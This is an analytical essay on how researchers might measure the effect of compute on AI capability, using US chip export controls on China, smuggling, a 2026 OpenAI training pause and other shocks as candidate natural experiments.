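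The relation between compute and capability is much weaker when methods differ. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and Alibaba released a reasoning version of its Qwen3 model 16 days later. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 100 times as much training compute as Alibaba, although it calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the ECI and the Qwen model scored 145.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Alibaba may have made up for having less compute by using better methods or learning from other companies' models, so this comparison alone doesn't show that compute hardly matters.

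A scaling test also leaves out how researchers discovered the techniques that every model in the family uses. They often needed experiments that used a lot of compute. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes human researchers, about a quarter of the effect of compute growth comes through experiments. If experimental compute alone drove algorithmic progress and the other parameters stayed the same, that share would be nearly half.

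A laboratory could measure this missing part by randomly assigning different compute budgets to research teams. After six months, it could train a model of the same size with each team's best method and compare the results. The teams would have to keep their findings to themselves, because a team with little compute could otherwise copy a team with more, which would hide the effect of compute. Even then, a method that worked in a small experiment might fail in a large training run.

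### What a natural experiment needs

Laboratories have little reason to withhold compute from some of their own researchers, so forecasters also look for natural experiments. A hypothetical example is a warehouse fire that destroys chips bound for some laboratories but not others. The fire would work as a natural experiment only if it reduced the compute those laboratories could use, had a cause unrelated to how good their models were, and affected the models only through compute.

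If the affected laboratories ended up with half as much compute as the others and scored 4 points lower a year later, a doubling of compute would be worth about 4 points. But if they had rented replacements, so that their compute fell by only a quarter, a doubling would be worth nearly 10 points. The researcher therefore needs to know how much compute the laboratories lost after renting any replacements. Her estimate would also be wrong if they had used the insurance money to hire more researchers.

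Real events usually fail at least one of these conditions. Progress in AI did not cause the war in Iran, but according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, even a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the growth of computing capacity. Forecasters therefore probably can't learn much from the war about how compute affects AI capability.

### Chip export controls on China

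The largest outside change in compute so far began in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, explain that the first rule covered chips that met two conditions. They had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and their "total processing performance" had to be at least 4,800:

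performance = trillions of operations a second × bits in each number.

Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, just over the limit. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800, essentially the same chip with slower connections, and did much the same with the more powerful H100. The rules have changed several times since:

| Date | Rule change | What followed |
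|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts chips above both limits | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | US tightens the limits to cover those chips | Nvidia sells the much slower H20 |
| April 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20 | Smuggling increases |
| July 2025 | US lifts the H20 restriction | China restricts H20 imports |
| December 2025 | US agrees to sales of the faster H200, for a 25% fee | Nvidia prepares to supply China |
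| January 2026 | US considers H200 licences case by case, with volume caps | China approves purchases by three large firms |

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip of 2025 had 23.6 times the processing performance of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. Its performance per dollar was only 5.16 times the H20's and 2.57 times the H200's. Performance per dollar matters more for this question, because a firm can partly make up for slow chips by buying more of them.

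The United States imposed the controls partly to slow China's progress in AI, so they were not entirely independent of capability. Still, the October 2022 rule applied to every Chinese laboratory regardless of how its research was going. The April 2025 restriction is harder to treat as an outside shock, because it came about three months after DeepSeek released R1. If US officials tighten the rules when Chinese models do well, the controls will look less harmful to Chinese progress than they are.

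### Comparing laboratories before and after

A standard way to study such a policy is to compare the change in the affected group with the change in a group it didn't affect. For yearly capability gains, the estimate would be

effect = (China after − China before) − (US after − US before).

Suppose Chinese laboratories gained 6 ECI points a year before October 2022 and 11 afterwards, while US laboratories gained 8 and then 16. The estimated effect of the export controls would be 5 − 8, or −3 points a year. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have sped up by the same amount without the controls.

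That assumption is hard to defend here. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule, and US laboratories then attracted far more money than Chinese ones. Figures for the period before the rule would also be very uncertain, since the ECI starts only in December 2021 and Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries starts in 2023.

The controls may also have helped US laboratories, which would make those laboratories a poor comparison group. In early 2026 Nvidia built about 250,000 H200s for China. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Nvidia then reportedly halted production while waiting for Beijing to approve imports, and used the capacity to meet US demand for its next generation of chips. If restrictions on sales to China leave more chips for US firms, the formula counts some of the American gain as a Chinese loss.

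Comparing Chinese laboratories with one another would avoid some of these problems. If compute matters, laboratories that had stockpiled chips before each rule should have kept up better than those that hadn't. But the laboratories with stockpiles may also have had more money or better managers, and researchers would need to know how many chips each one had.

The looser rules of 2026 offer a test in the other direction, since they could increase China's compute. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites reports that more than 400,000 H200 chips could reach leading Chinese firms. Epoch AI's estimates imply that, if all of them arrived, they would add roughly a fifth to the AI compute China had at the end of 2025. At the rate in the Llama and Qwen test, a fifth more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 9%, an increase that takes 11 days on METR's recent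 trend. The effect could be larger at the few firms that got the chips, but it would be hard to see in a national comparison.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI finds that between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best US ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. But Stanford's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March 2026.

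A small percentage lead can represent several months of progress, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. The best models scored a little over 150 on the ECI at the end of 2025, so a 2.7% lead would be about 4 points. At 15 points a year, US laboratories take more than three months to gain that much.

Estimates of the gap in months also depend on the method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that laboratories release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches a leading US one exactly. DeepSeek's R1 scored between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 on the ECI. It came out 130 days after o1-mini and 34 days after o1, so either four months or one could be a reasonable estimate of the gap.

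A similar discrepancy appears in newer data on open-weight models, many of the strongest of which are Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by four months, or by 8 points, but 8 points of progress usually takes six or seven months. A forecaster who switches from one measure to the other could easily mistake the difference for an effect of the export controls.

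### How much compute did China lose?

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which would probably raise it to about 8%. A separate estimate based on customs records is that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China, including chips made there, and 72% is in the United States.

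Chinese firms also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100 chips), including access to Western cloud services. Its own estimate, based on the workloads that Chinese companies run, is 2.8 million. The second figure relies heavily on guesswork, as the article acknowledges, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks.

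China's own chip industry can't yet make up the shortfall. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. IFP estimates that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China.

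But the controls caused only part of the gap in compute, because Chinese laboratories would have had less even without them. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told the House committee that Chinese laboratories are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

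Suppose a Chinese firm has 22% of an American rival's budget, about the ratio of Alibaba's planned yearly spending to Microsoft's spending, but only 8% of its compute. With equal prices and access, the firm would have had 22% of the rival's compute. The rival's 12.5-fold advantage would then be the product of a factor of about 4.5 from money and 2.8 from the controls. This division is uncertain because the controls could also have reduced the firm's budget, since investors have less reason to fund a data centre if they doubt that it can get good chips.

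The controls may also end up increasing China's supply of chips. Kyle Chan argues that they pushed the Chinese government and chipmakers into a much larger effort to build a domestic industry. He also argues that they slow China's AI in the near term but are unlikely to stop it in the long run. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. The measured effect of the controls could therefore be different in 2030 than in 2025.

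### Did the controls fail?

Many commentators concluded from DeepSeek's success that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* suggests that they may be speeding up China's progress. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, call hardware controls futile and point to Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which did well against leading open models of the time. Tencent says in its documentation that it trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia could then legally sell to China.

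Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures imply that its processing performance is only about 15% of the H200's, which is the same as the H100's. The H20 has more memory than the usual H100, though, which helps with large models. Tencent's result therefore shows that good engineering can produce a strong model with weak chips, but no one knows what the same engineers would have achieved with better ones.

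RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) disputes that scarcity caused the efficiency gains, since US laboratories also keep getting more from a fixed amount of compute. RAND also argues that export controls are a growing constraint and were never an absolute barrier. If that's right, a strong Chinese model released soon after a rule change is weak evidence against the controls.

DeepSeek trained V3 on a few thousand H800s, which were legal for the first year of export controls. Its parent company had bought its A100s before the controls began. We therefore can't infer from V3 how DeepSeek would have done if the stricter 2023 limits had applied from the start. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes part of DeepSeek's success to failures in how the US carried out the earlier controls.

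Smuggling replaced some of the lost compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute there. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The estimate combines indictments and reports of missing chips with reports on how many vendors sell banned chips in China and how much each one sells.

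Smugglers also seem to have responded quickly to changes in the rules. Between the H20's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 restriction, China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, or roughly 50,000 a quarter. During the next three months, resellers sold more than $1 billion of banned chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100s. Some of that trade would have happened anyway, but a researcher who assumed the supply had stopped would greatly overestimate the shock.

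The controls also leave a gap for remote access, because they restrict where chips can be sent but generally allow Chinese firms to rent them abroad. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia, and that the cloud company Aolani was deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If a B200 has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, as Epoch AI's figures imply, those chips are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s.

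These ways of getting chips can make compute look less important than it is. If Chinese labs have a seventh as much compute as US labs and trail them by seven months, each halving of compute corresponds to a delay of about two and a half months. If rented chips raise their compute to a quarter of the US level, the same lag works out to three and a half months per halving. Neither figure measures the effect of compute alone, since the countries also differ in money, researchers and priorities.

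Chinese laboratories can also benefit from methods discovered with other laboratories' compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about a fifth of the training compute of GPT-4, yet it scored 19 points higher on the ECI. Its developers could draw on almost three years of methods developed since GPT-4, many of them from laboratories with far more compute for experiments. The gap between the countries therefore partly reflects how long copying takes. If every laboratory lost compute at once, they would all have fewer discoveries to copy, so forecasters shouldn't use the small gap between the countries to predict the effect of a worldwide cut.

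Distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, has a similar effect. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models on a large scale. The House committee says that without stolen capabilities and Western hardware, China "could not field a competitive AI industry", though the committee was also arguing for new laws. Kyle Chan, however, says that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations of their own.

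The controls probably cut the compute available to Chinese laboratories by a meaningful amount and made their models less capable, though how much less is unknown. A gap of a few months doesn't show that the controls made no difference, because Chinese models might have been better with free access to chips. It also doesn't show that scarcity helped the laboratories, because using each chip better may not fully make up for having fewer.

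### Could anyone detect the 2026 training pauses?

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it had paused part of its training for two weeks over safety concerns. A pause has to last long enough for its effect to stand out from the errors in the index, but it otherwise seems like a good natural experiment because training stops on a known date.

The best ECI score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so two weeks is worth

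15 × 2/52 ≈ 0.6 points.

Epoch AI's revisions to its index can change a model's score by about as much as the effect of a two-week halt. The score for OpenAI's o1 differs by 0.4 points between editions, and the score for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 144.03 to 144.63. The whole effect of a halt could therefore appear or disappear when Epoch AI adds new benchmark results.

The uncertainty within each edition is larger still. The 90% interval for o1 runs from 140.92 to 143.72, which implies a standard error of about 0.85 points. If two scores have independent errors of that size, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.2 points and must exceed 2.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. Progress would have to stop completely for about eight weeks to create a difference that large, and for nearly 12 weeks to give a researcher an 80% chance of detecting the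 effect.

Errors that affect both scores equally would make a two-week delay easier to detect, but irregular releases make it harder. Between September 2024 and April 2025, new record scores came 96, 104 and 16 days apart and raised the best score by about 6, 2 and 2.4 points. A release delayed by two weeks would not stand out. Such a delay is also hard to detect in METR's time horizon. At its recent rate of growth, the horizon lengthens by about 12% in two weeks, whereas METR's change of tasks in 2026 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

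The pause is also a poor test of how compute affects progress, because OpenAI kept its chips. It may have used them for experiments or to serve customers, so progress could have continued elsewhere in the company. Other laboratories could also have set new records during the pause. The timing also depended on capability, because OpenAI paused over concerns about what its most capable models might do.

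A long pause at one laboratory would be more useful if the laboratory tested its unreleased AI models on the same tasks every week and published how it had used its chips. Researchers could then see whether progress slowed during the pause and whether it sped up afterwards. They could also check whether funding fell, since the models in which capability drives spending predict that a long halt would discourage investors.

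### A mining network and a halt to approvals

In economics, an "instrument" is an outside event or quantity that changes one variable and can affect the outcome only through that variable. Two recent candidates in AI are a rise in the price of renting graphics chips, which some people attribute to the mining network Pearl, and a pause in approvals for data centres in Texas.

Miners earn cryptocurrency by running calculations. If Pearl's miners rented chips that AI developers would otherwise have used, they reduced the supply of compute for a reason unrelated to progress in AI. A smaller supply raises rental prices, but prices also rise when better models attract more users. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to know how many chips the miners rented and when. She could then check whether rental prices followed mining rewards, although cryptocurrency prices may also rise and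 fall with enthusiasm for technology companies.

Higher rental prices also affect some developers much more than others. Large laboratories mostly own their chips or rent them under long contracts, so a few expensive months would mainly hurt start-ups and universities. A researcher could compare developers who rent by the hour with those on fixed contracts, but would need records of the experiments they cancelled. The comparison could provide a good deal of evidence about small developers, but very little about the models at the top of the ECI.

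The Texas pause could affect the large laboratories, but not for some time. A data centre takes one to three years to build, so a project without approval in 2026 would probably not have contributed to a model before 2027 anyway. Developers can also build in other states or rent capacity elsewhere. If officials paused approvals because AI companies had asked for too much electricity, the success of AI models would again have partly caused the pause.

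A researcher could usefully compare firms whose projects won approval just before the pause with firms whose similar projects were still waiting, because the timing of approval around the cut-off may have been largely luck. The researcher would have to find out which laboratory each project was meant to serve, and there are probably too few such projects to give a precise answer.

Both shocks are also small compared with the industry's growth. Epoch AI estimates that new chip capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a 5% cut sets the industry back only about 20 days. Even if capability kept exactly in step with new capacity, the cut would lower the best ECI score by about 0.8 points.
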